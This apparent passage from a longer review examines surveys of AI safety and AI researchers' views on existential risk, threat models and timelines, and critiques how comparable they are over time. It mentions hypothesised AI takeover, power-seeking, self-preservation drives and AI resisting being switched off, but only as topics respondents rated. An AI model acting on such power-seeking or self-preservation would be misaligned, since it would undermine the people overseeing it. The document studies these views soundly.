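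The median respondent still gave a combined 50% to "Superintelligence" and the two parts of Christiano's essay, which all involve misaligned systems, so respondents had not moved to a relaxed view of AI either. Some of the probability that "Superintelligence" lost may have moved to the other two scenarios.

### Seventeen interviews after ChatGPT

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) was better timed to detect the effect of language models. Its author interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, published the results. One of the main questions was whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how this would most likely happen. Most interviewees took this to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which need not involve extinction.

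The most common answer was still a takeover by misaligned AI. Seven people accepted that story to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer let the conversations vary and not everyone discussed every topic, so the other eight were not necessarily undecided, and each count is the minimum number who held that view.

Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the takeover story, based his argument on how language models behave. The older worry was that AI would follow instructions too literally, like a genie granting wishes. Turner pointed out that a person can briefly describe a small program to a model and usually get what they had in mind, without listing everything the program should not do. He still thought an AI might take over if a human told it to. Jamie Bernardi also thought that the older picture had failed, but was less reassured. Bernardi suggested that because today's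 systems learn from vast amounts of human data, they might learn power-seeking from people without having to reason their way to it.

Other interviewees feared different outcomes. Nora Belrose gave AI takeover about a 1% chance and a permanent, extreme concentration of wealth and power about 5%. Gillian Hadfield described a scenario in which AI systems that cannot follow social and legal rules are built into banking and law, until people stop trusting those institutions and the economy collapses. Filan imagined an AI economy in which people gradually become unnecessary and are left with something like a wildlife preserve. Four interviewees doubted that any simple story would describe what happens.

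The interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected, but the answers are not comparable with those from 2020, so they don't show whether opinion had moved. In 2020 respondents divided probability among fixed options, whereas the interviewees described whatever they thought most likely. The 2020 median of 50% for three misalignment scenarios is an amount of probability, while the interview figure of seven people out of 17 is a head count. If everyone in one group gives takeover 50%, and half of another group gives it 100% and the rest 0%, the two groups have the same average but quite different opinions.

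The choice of interviewees would also make a comparison unreliable. The interviewer looked for people who varied in opinion and background, were senior, and were easy to reach. This is a reasonable way to collect arguments, but it makes unusual views more common in the sample than in the field. Several interviewees criticised MIRI's approach, but nobody from MIRI was available, so the sample lacked the people most likely to defend the original scenario. MIRI had been among the organisations invited in 2020.

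Filan took part in both projects, but his answers can't be compared because the individual responses from 2020 are not public, and in the discussion of the survey he has disclosed only his unease about the definition. *Big Picture AI Safety* refers readers to the 2020 survey for a more rigorous treatment of the same question, though it gives the sample as 135, which is the number of people invited.

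### A survey of the wider AI field

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts more broadly. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements. For example, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, 35% that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 51% that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced systems. More than three quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

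The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own were also more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that an off switch would be enough. Others expected AI to behave like an agent that might resist control. Because several answers vary together, this looks more like evidence of a general picture than anything in the 2020 results. Field also found that people who knew the vocabulary of alignment research were more worried, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. It could equally be that people who are already worried are more likely to read about alignment.

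Field did ask the same people twice, but only minutes apart. Participants rated the statements, read one of four short passages, and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned of dangers from technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Even a clear result would have been weak evidence of how views change over several years of watching language models improve.

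Field's survey includes too few alignment researchers to serve as a second wave of the 2020 survey. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample. The published percentages for occupation fit a total of 86 answers, eight of them from safety researchers, but every average for that group is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that the averages come from only seven people. The safety researchers' average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale of 1 to 5, against 3.27 for academics. Most of the safety researchers came from the same Cambridge fellowship programme as Field. The survey's statements also refer to catastrophic risk in general, so a respondent who had moved from fearing a sudden takeover to fearing a war could give the same answers before and after.

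### The missing second wave

No one appears to have surveyed alignment researchers about the 2020 scenarios again. Several later surveys cover similar topics, but each had different respondents or different questions.

The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* covered a similar population at a useful time. It went to 229 people knowledgeable about AI governance in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. Its questions covered the total risk from AI and plans for reducing it, but did not divide the risk by scenario. The same is true of a poll of attendees at a 2026 summit on existential risk.

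Other researchers have asked about particular dangers. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports how 120 AI experts and 400 American voters rated the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios, from biased decisions to an AI arms race. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey, sent to more than 4,000 AI researchers, that included an open-ended question about what worried them most.

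*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of risks. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing other people's reasons. They gave the highest probability of catastrophe, 21.5% within five years, to AI with dangerous capabilities. But this category covers misuse, misalignment and accidents, which were separate categories or absent in 2020. A catastrophe could also mean a million deaths or losses of $100 billion, far short of the permanent ruin Clarke and colleagues had in mind. And because each risk had its own probability, the experts could raise one without lowering the others.

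*Solving the Right Problem*, a project by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, may become a more direct successor. It aims for agreement among researchers on existential threat models, but its first stage is a review of published scenarios.

Clarke and colleagues put a copy of their questionnaire online so others could repeat it. Anyone repeating it would have to leave it unchanged. If they added a seventh option, such as a gradual loss of human control, it would draw probability away from the original six, and "Superintelligence" would again seem to have lost support.

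## Surveys on how hard alignment is and how great the risk

Three surveys, from 2021, 2024 and 2026, record what people in the field thought about the total risk or how the technical work was going. The first predates ChatGPT and the other two follow it. Two of the surveys produced headline figures only five points apart, but the difference is not reliable evidence of a change in views, because each survey had its own questions and respondents.

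### Two questions in May 2021

Over 23 days in May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed roughly 117 people who worked on long-term risk from AI, and 44 (38%) replied. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) lists the recipients as MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and the relevant staff of OpenAI, DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy. Clarke and colleagues had sent their questionnaire to several of these organisations nine months earlier.

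For the first question, respondents gave the probability that "the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have ..." because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". For the second, they gave the probability of the same outcome because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

In the first question, Bensinger asked respondents to compare the actual future with the future of a world that puts enormous effort into safety. For example, ten thousand of the best researchers, running as computer emulations of human brains, would work on safety for the equivalent of 200 years and finish well before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do.

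The median answers to the two questions were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Answers to each ranged from about 2% to 98%. The middle half of answers to the second question fell between roughly 15% and 60%.

Many respondents warned that their numbers were unstable. One wrote that a few more hours' thought, or a different mood, could shift the figures by tens of percentage points. Another gave only ranges, 10–50% for the first question and 10–90% for the second.

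The comments also show that respondents understood the questions differently. One answered 50% to the second question but had counted futures in which nobody ever builds AI advanced enough to bring about a near-ideal world. With the same views, this respondent would have answered about 15% on the narrower reading they found most plausible.

Another respondent didn't know whether "drastically less" covered a future that is wonderful but could have been far better, and gave an answer between those the two readings would produce. The first question was ambiguous too. One respondent, who answered 68%, included cases in which some people do enough research but others fail to apply it. Another excluded everything to do with deployment, and answered 20% to the first question and 50% to the second.

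Two respondents volunteered comments about change in their views. One, who worked at OpenAI and had been in the field for about six years, noticed that their estimates had hardly changed in the previous two years, a period that included the release of GPT-3. The other said that one of their answers was partly anchored on statements from a year or two earlier and might need revising. An estimate can stay the same because new evidence gave no reason to change it, or because the person hasn't reconsidered it.

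### Whether current research is on track

Early in 2024, AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, posted an open call on LessWrong for a survey about the state of that research. About 125 people took part. They rated each statement on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, first to give their own view and later to predict what the alignment community believes (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*).

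Respondents generally disagreed that current research is on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, and the most common answer was "somewhat disagree". They also doubted that existing research programmes cover the range of plausible approaches. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, though that wording combines two different policies.

The same people were not pessimistic, however, about the field making significant progress before AGI, according to AE Studio's companion article, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The two answers are compatible, since a field can make a lot of progress and still not finish in time. But someone who quoted only one of them would describe the field as either worried or hopeful, depending on which they chose.

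Readers questioned whether these were the right 125 people. AE Studio's open call, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, offered a $40 donation to a safety organisation for each researcher who took part, and encouraged anyone "associated with alignment" to answer. Kai Williams saw the call in the online workspace of AI Safety Camp, a training programme short of money, and filled in the survey largely for the donation. He was not sure he counted as an alignment researcher. AI Safety Camp received 37 of the 93 donations.

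Another reader quit the survey halfway because it was long, and suspected that senior people would do the same. Cameron Berg replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Only seven of 124 participants said they were involved with AI Safety Camp.

These figures show that the sample did not consist of hobbyists, but a year's experience is not much for a survey about how a field has changed. Only about 40% had been involved for two years or more, so most respondents had arrived after early 2022 and could not have held a professional view from before GPT-3. Seniority may also affect the answers. Williams found that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported a pause or slowdown, against about 75% of those who had not. If a later survey reached more published researchers, support would seem to fall even if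 no one had changed their view.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

AE Studio's paired statements also test how well alignment researchers know each other's opinions. Respondents correctly predicted which research their colleagues found promising. They rated evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) and interpretability (the study of models' inner workings) highest, and theoretical work lowest.

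Respondents were worse at predicting their colleagues' views on other subjects. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought that the community did. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), a later article from AE Studio, reports that around 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also make AI more capable, and around 65% disagreed that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive aims. They expected their colleagues to be considerably more hostile to capabilities work than they were. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making progress.

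In each case respondents thought the field was more alarmed than the answers showed. Someone who had believed the same for years and then saw the answers could conclude that alignment researchers had grown calmer, even if their views had not changed. Alternatively, respondents may have been thinking of the field's best-known writers and been right about them, while the open call reached a different group.

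In 2017, after talking to a researcher outside MIRI, Bensinger guessed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, OpenAI and DeepMind would give more than a 10% probability to the claim that the future would permanently lose much of its value because the research community failed to solve at least one technical safety problem. The first question in the 2021 survey is close to this claim.

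Nineteen people in 2021 named one of those organisations and described themselves as technical or strategy researchers. Eleven of them (58%) gave an answer above 10%, as did ten of the 15 who did technical research (67%). Bensinger thought the shortfall was probably due in part to shifts in the field since 2017, but that the result also cast some doubt on the original guess.

Bensinger's 2017 guess cannot serve as a baseline, because it is one person's estimate of other people's views. Opinion has moved if the guess was accurate, but the true figure may already have been 58% in 2017, in which case Bensinger misjudged it and opinion stayed the same. Only a survey from 2017 could show which is true.

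The result also depends heavily on where Bensinger set the threshold. Of the eight researchers who did not give more than 10%, five gave exactly 10%. Had the guess been that 80% would say "10% or more", the result would have been 16 out of 19, or 84%, and the guess would have looked correct. People who are unsure of a probability tend to choose round numbers, so putting the threshold on a round number can greatly affect the count.

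Guesses can also be too low. *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* (Bensinger, 2021) described the survey and invited predictions a few days before the results came out. One reader expected a median of 6% and a mean of 14% on the first question, but the actual figures were 20% and about 30%. Anyone who used that prediction as the earlier measurement would wrongly conclude that the field's median estimate had more than tripled in under a week.

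### A summit in February 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk, surveyed attendees before the event. They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to publication. One critic complained that the invitations had favoured a single circle.

The organisers asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people answered 70% or more.

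Respondents disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One would not apply the term to a future in which humanity's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if people as they are today no longer existed. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but said such a future might not be bad. A third asked how much control most people have over their own lives even now.

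The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, slightly favouring fewer resources. Takeover by humans using AI, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. When respondents chose up to three kinds of work that most deserved significantly more resources, technical safety research came tenth out of 14.

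The organisers asked where the next unit of effort should go, so these answers need not mean that a group so concerned about AI has changed its threat model. Someone can believe that misaligned AI is the greatest danger and still think that it already receives most of the attention. Some respondents may also have assumed a fixed budget, which would have forced them to cut one area to raise another, while others assumed the total could grow.

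The lean towards fewer resources for misaligned takeover also came almost entirely from respondents who expected AGI later. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, and asked when there would be a 50% chance of it existing. The median answer was 2033. Respondents who answered 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources, while those who gave later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. If rapid progress led the second group to expect AGI sooner, the average might shift towards more resources without anyone having reconsidered how dangerous misaligned AI is.

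### 30% in 2021 and 25% in 2026

The median answer to Bensinger's second question, about AI systems that don't do what people intended, was 30%, and the median at the summit was 25%. The questions were different, so the medians can't show whether fear of AI fell or stayed about the same over the years in which language models spread. The five-point difference is also small compared with the spread of answers, which covered almost the whole scale.

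| | Bensinger, May 2021 | Summit, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The future is drastically less valuable than it could have been | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Cause | Too little technical safety research (first question); AI systems not doing what their deployers intended (second) | Any |
| Time limit | None | Before 2100 |
| Respondents | 44 people from organisations working on AI risk | 59 attendees of a meeting on existential risk |
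| Purpose | To check a claim about what safety researchers believe | Partly to explore disagreement over how to allocate resources |
| Median | 20%; 30% | 25% |
| Mean | About 30%; about 40% | 34% |

Suppose three researchers each answered 30% to Bensinger's second question in 2021 and 25% at the summit. For simplicity, suppose also that the two outcomes are the same and that all three put the risk before 2100 from causes other than misaligned AI at 5%.

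The first still gives misaligned AI a 30% chance of ruining the future, with 20 points of that before 2100, so at the summit she answers 20 plus 5, or 25%. The second has lowered his estimate by a third, to 20%, but puts all of it before 2100, so he also answers 25%. The third has raised her estimate to 40%, but expects half of that risk to come after 2100, so she answers 25% too.

A time limit lowers the answer and including every cause raises it, so no one can tell whether the 2026 figure is too high or too low. The surveys might also disagree about which futures count as bad outcomes. Only the 2021 survey might count a future in which people live well but fall far short of what was possible, and only the 2026 survey might count a happy future run by machines.

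Other surveys show roughly how much such details matter. Clarke and colleagues' respondents gave a median probability of 10% for a catastrophe at any time and 5% for one in the next 50 years, so a time limit halved the median within a single survey. The effect would probably be smaller now, because people who expect AGI in the 2030s should expect most of the danger well before 2100.

Changing the survey can have a large effect on the results. Clarke and colleagues' question included misuse and wars made catastrophic by AI, which Bensinger's second question mostly left out, so Clarke's figures should have been higher. Instead, Clarke's median was 10% and mean 23%, against Bensinger's 30% and about 40%. The surveys were only nine months apart and went to several of the same organisations, so the threefold difference in medians is hard to explain as a change of mind.

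One suggested explanation for the gap between the medians is that more of Bensinger's respondents came from MIRI, whose staff are unusually pessimistic. Five of the 27 people who gave an affiliation worked there, and those five had a mean of 80% on the second question, against 28% for the other 22. But removing them from the full sample lowers only the mean, to about 35%, and leaves the median at 30%. Some of the people who gave no affiliation may also have worked at MIRI, but a few pessimists cannot easily account for the gap.

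The format may have contributed more. Clarke and colleagues offered a list of probabilities that began at 0.0001% and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%. This may have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger's respondents filled in a blank. Some of them knew that Bensinger thought the risk was high, and some had been following the online argument that prompted the survey.

Larger surveys outside the alignment field show similar effects. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and worded a question about the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in three ways. The share who put the chance above 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the wording.

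Who answers a survey can affect the results far more than how its questions are worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard of people attending a talk on existential risk, which used nearly the same wording as one of those questions. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the range 40–60%, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. People who come to such a talk are likely to be worried already, but the audience also answered more than two years after the researchers, so the gap does not measure the effect of selection alone. It is still much larger than the five-point difference between 2021 and 2026.

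A claim of "no change" therefore needs as much support as a claim of change. It assumes that the effects of differences in outcome, cause, time limit and respondents cancel out, and nobody has measured those effects well enough to check. Asking some of the 2021 respondents Bensinger's original questions again would be a better test than adjusting the existing figures.

### Risk as a measure of difficulty

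Risk estimates would be a poor measure of difficulty even if the surveys matched, because they also reflect effort, time and, as in Russell's argument about unregulated companies, whether the builders use what researchers discover. A rough formula shows how these combine:

risk = B × [U + (1 − U) × N]

B is the probability that someone builds AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. U is the probability that the technical problem is still unsolved by then, and N is the probability that the builders fail to apply a solution that exists. The formula assumes that powerful AI built without a solution in place always ends in catastrophe, which many researchers would dispute, but it is enough to show the problem.

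Suppose a researcher is certain that someone will build such AI, so B is 1. She starts with U at 20% and N at 10%, which makes the risk 28%. Experiments with language models then persuade her that alignment is easier than she thought, so she lowers U to 10%. She also comes to believe that competition will lead companies to cut corners, so she raises N to 30%. Her risk estimate is now 37%. A survey would record that she had become more pessimistic, even though she had become more optimistic about the technical question.

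Timing can have the same effect through U. Someone who has always thought alignment needs another 15 years of work will worry far more if AGI now seems likely in seven years than if it seemed likely in 30. At the summit, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences over dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The published figures do not show how much of the rest came from disagreement about difficulty.

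AE Studio's statement about being on track has the same weakness. A respondent could disagree with it because alignment is very hard, because too few people work on it, or because AGI is close. If funding rose sharply, a second survey might find more agreement even though no one had changed their view of the problem itself.

Bensinger's first question comes closer to measuring how hard alignment is, since it concerns the harm that a huge research effort would prevent. But respondents could give a low probability either because they think alignment is easy and the field will manage without the extra effort, or because they think it is impossible and even ten thousand researchers working for 200 years would fail. One MIRI respondent answered 26% to the first question and 66% to the second, and listed the chance that alignment is impossible among the reasons for the gap.

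The imagined effort also assumes different political conditions. Another respondent pointed out that a civilisation willing to do 200 years of research first must be willing to accept slower or less competitive AI, and that this patience alone would remove most of the risk.

A direct question about difficulty would use a scale of effort like Olah's. *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, uses such a scale. Its author would respond with far more funding if alignment is on the scale of the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money. If alignment is impossible, the author thinks the only rational course is to enforce a pause before AGI.

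Two people can give the same p(doom) while disagreeing about how hard alignment is. One may say 30% because they think alignment is manageable engineering work that hurried companies might skip. Another may say 30% because they think alignment is impossible, but that governments will probably stop anyone from building the systems that need it.

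## Polls repeated over time

The medians from 2021 and 2026 were hard to compare because almost everything about the two surveys differed. Asking the same kind of people the same questions at both dates removes much of that difficulty. If a question's wording raises answers by five points each time, subtracting one average from the other cancels that effect, and any remaining difference comes from chance or a change in the group.

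Finding out which members of a group changed their minds requires a panel, which polls the same people more than once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives a small example. It matches the answers that 89 people gave to the same questions before and after the Harvard talk on existential risk in March 2026. Their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Two separate polls of the audience could have shown that rise, but the matched answers also show that 29 people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

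Matched answers also show who changed their estimate. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. Two people are too few to establish anything about experts, but nobody could have noticed their change without matched answers.

The study measures very short-term change, because people answered within minutes of hearing the case, when the pressure to agree with it is greatest. The speaker, MIRI's president Nate Soares, is also one of the study's two authors. The form offered ranges instead of exact figures, so someone who went from 41% to 59% would count as unchanged.

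### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The longest-running repeated poll in the field is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, led by Katja Grace at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. It goes to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues, mostly machine-learning conferences. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The survey is a repeated cross-section, with a new sample for each wave.

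The respondents are AI researchers in general, and few of them work on alignment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods, Grace gives a rough upper limit on the share who do. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and almost any safety researcher would say so. If everyone in that 10.3% had lowered their risk estimate by ten percentage points since the previous wave, the average for the whole sample would have fallen by about one point, so even a large change of view among alignment researchers would barely show in the Expert Survey's results.

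The survey is relevant to Krueger's report that established AI researchers began to worry about extinction from 2021 onwards, because it polls such researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the following main series.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Publication venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
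| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

AI Impacts reported the fourth wave in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that expected dates moved earlier again, but not by how much.

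### A median that stayed at 5%

In the risk series, respondents assume that machines able to do every task will exist at some point, and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% in all three waves, over seven years in which language models went from a specialist topic to a product that millions of people used.

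The median did not change between 2022 and 2023, but the rest of the distribution did. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed the same because so many people chose round numbers. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%, so about a fifth of the sample answered 5% or slightly more. When the median falls within a cluster like this, it can stay the same even as answers above and below it change.

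The median also came close to changing in 2022. If a dozen or so of the 559 people who answered the question that year had given 10% instead of 5%, the median would have been 10%. The series would then have run 5%, 10%, 5%, which would have looked like a sharp rise in alarm followed by a sharp fall.

Some of the fall in the mean may come from people who stopped partway through the questionnaire. About a quarter of the 2022 respondents never answered this question, compared with 3% in 2023. If those who stopped were less worried than those who continued, the 2022 mean was too high. But this can't explain the whole fall. Even if all the missing respondents had answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been about 10.6%, still above the 2023 mean of 9%.

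So the published researchers became, if anything, slightly less inclined to expect the worst over the 14 months in which ChatGPT appeared and hundreds of scientists and executives signed a public statement about extinction. This does not refute Krueger, because a few dozen prominent scientists could have become worried without affecting the average of such a large field, and his own acquaintances are not a random sample of it. The table also gives him some support, because the share who wanted a higher priority for safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022. Respondents rated priority relative to the current level, so if society was already giving safety research more attention by 2022, they wanted an increase from a higher base, and opinion changed by more than the 19 points suggest.

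### Thirteen years in fourteen months

Expected dates, by contrast, moved 13 years earlier between the second and third waves. In the first wave, respondents collectively gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. That year was 2060 in the second wave and 2047 in the third.

The forecast date barely moved before 2022 partly because it is counted in calendar years. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the expected wait had shortened from 45 years to 37. If researchers had still thought in 2022 that such machines were 45 years away, the date would have moved back to 2067. By 2023 the expected wait was down to 24 years. By either measure, forecasts changed much faster after the middle of 2022 than before it.

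Narrower forecasts moved less uniformly. Of the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 waves, respondents in 2023 expected 21 sooner and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. AI Impacts reports that the expected date for automating respondents' own occupation, AI researcher, moved 25 years earlier.

The move from 2060 to 2047 more likely came from many researchers revising their dates than from different researchers answering, although the survey has no repeat answers from the same person with which to count the revisions. Turnover is less likely to explain a fast change than a slow one, but how much less depends on how many people were new. A simple calculation treats the date as a plain average and assumes that everyone who was not new still said 2060. If a fifth of the 2023 population had arrived since the last wave, the newcomers would have had to say 1995, a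 date already past, to bring the average down to 2047. If half were new, they would only have had to say 2034, and plenty of people do expect something of the kind about then. So large a share of newcomers is possible, because someone who publishes at a conference one year may not do so the next. Even so, it would be strange if the new half's dates were 26 years earlier than the old half's.

If they did, this is the sudden, field-wide shift one would expect if language models changed people's minds. But the shift was in forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, and the same people's median estimate for the worst outcome did not change. Inferring a change in one from a change in the other would have been wrong for this population.

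### Changes in the questionnaire and the sample

Repeating a survey only helps if the survey stays the same, and this one changed in a few ways between 2022 and 2023. Grace and her colleagues had previously contacted researchers who published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 they added four more venues. They found that the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers that closely resembled those of the full sample, so the added venues explain little of the 13-year change.

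The 2023 wave also asked half of the respondents new questions about particular dangers, such as misinformation and authoritarian control, before any mention of extinction. This order might lower their extinction estimates by drawing attention to milder outcomes, or raise them by making people anxious. Because respondents were assigned at random, comparing the two halves could measure the effect. The researchers tested another change this way. They added an example about biased AI to the question on safety research for a random half of the respondents, found that it made no difference, and pooled the answers.

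The questions about extinction are weaker evidence of change over time. Grace and her colleagues asked 149 people one version in 2022 and 1,321 in 2023. They asked 162 people a second version in 2022 and 661 in 2023, and they asked a third, with a limit of 100 years, only in 2023. With only about 150 people answering each version in 2022, a difference of a few points between the years could easily be chance.

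### How much the wording matters

As the table shows, respondents expected machines to be able to do every occupation much later than every task: 75 years later in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The dates should be close together, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Nobody knows why the gap is so large, but the order and wording of the questions may have made full automation seem harder. The occupations question came after several others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and asked people to name a job that would be among the last to be automated.

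The two rows also show different trends. The date researchers expected hardly changed for six years on the tasks question and then moved 13 years earlier, while on the occupations question it moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. Someone who saw only the occupations question in 2022 would have concluded that AI researchers were losing confidence in rapid progress.

The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Half of the respondents said how many years it would be until the chance reached 50%. The other half gave the chance for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023 the first method put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift that made the news. It cannot have produced the shift, because both waves used both methods, and even the 34-year figure was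 below the previous year's combined figure of 37. Adamczewski (2024) writes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning each person's three answers into a curve and merging the curves into one forecast also requires a number of judgement calls.

Risk questions have the same weakness. In 2023, the median estimate was 5% for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances of any kind. The median was 10% when the question covered only cases caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from other researchers, in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on whether they had first seen the odds of rare events such as death by lightning.

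A trend can still be informative if each wave keeps the wording of the last. But small changes in wording can occur when people describe a survey secondhand. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, quotes the 69-year gap and describes the earlier milestone as machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. The respondents had considered machines that beat people at every task, which is a much higher bar. A pollster who took the question from the review would probably get earlier dates even if no one's opinion had changed.

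### Questions closer to alignment

Three questions in the Expert Survey concern the disputes among alignment researchers more directly than the headline figures do. The one about difficulty begins by summarizing Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents then compare this problem with other problems in AI. In 2023, 57% called it harder or much harder than the others, and 54% called it very important or among the most important in the field. Respondents in both 2022 and 2023 rated the problem harder, more important and more valuable to work on than respondents in 2016 did.

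If language models had persuaded AI researchers that alignment was easy, one would expect the opposite result. But most respondents had no special knowledge of alignment, and they were rating its difficulty relative to the rest of AI. If translation and programming became easier for machines between 2016 and 2022, alignment would look harder by comparison, even to someone whose view of it had not changed.

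Repeated questions also covered the sudden jump in capability on which Bostrom's argument relied. Respondents judged an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median answer was "even chance" in every wave. Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would become vastly better than people at all professions within two years of first matching them at every task, and the median stayed at 10%. When the period was 30 years, the median rose from 50% to 60% across the waves. Accounts of the field's history suggest that alignment researchers may have stopped expecting a sudden jump, but there is no sign that AI researchers at large have become less willing to consider one.

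Whether AI systems would seek power is a more direct question about threat models, but it appeared only in 2023. Respondents considered 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait for which the median answer was below an even chance. There are no earlier answers for comparison, so this opinion could equally be long-held or new.

### Panels of forecasters

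The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is closer to the design needed to measure changes of view because it polls the same experts repeatedly. In 2025 these experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them gave this an 81% chance and another quarter gave it only 30%.

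Once AI has solved a problem on that list, any new sample of experts will give a much higher figure, but the rise will be little evidence that their broader views have changed. A panel allows a better test because it polls the same people again. A solution should surprise the members who said 30% more than those who said 81%, so if evidence changes minds, the first group should also revise their other forecasts more. If neither group revises its other forecasts, the solution will not have changed their general views of AI.

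LEAP also shows the risk of reading survey answers as beliefs. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would do years of research in days or weeks and outdo any human software engineer. Gizmodo repeated the figure as the chance that the technology companies' timeline would come true. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the question asked members what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events, and the average answer was 23%.

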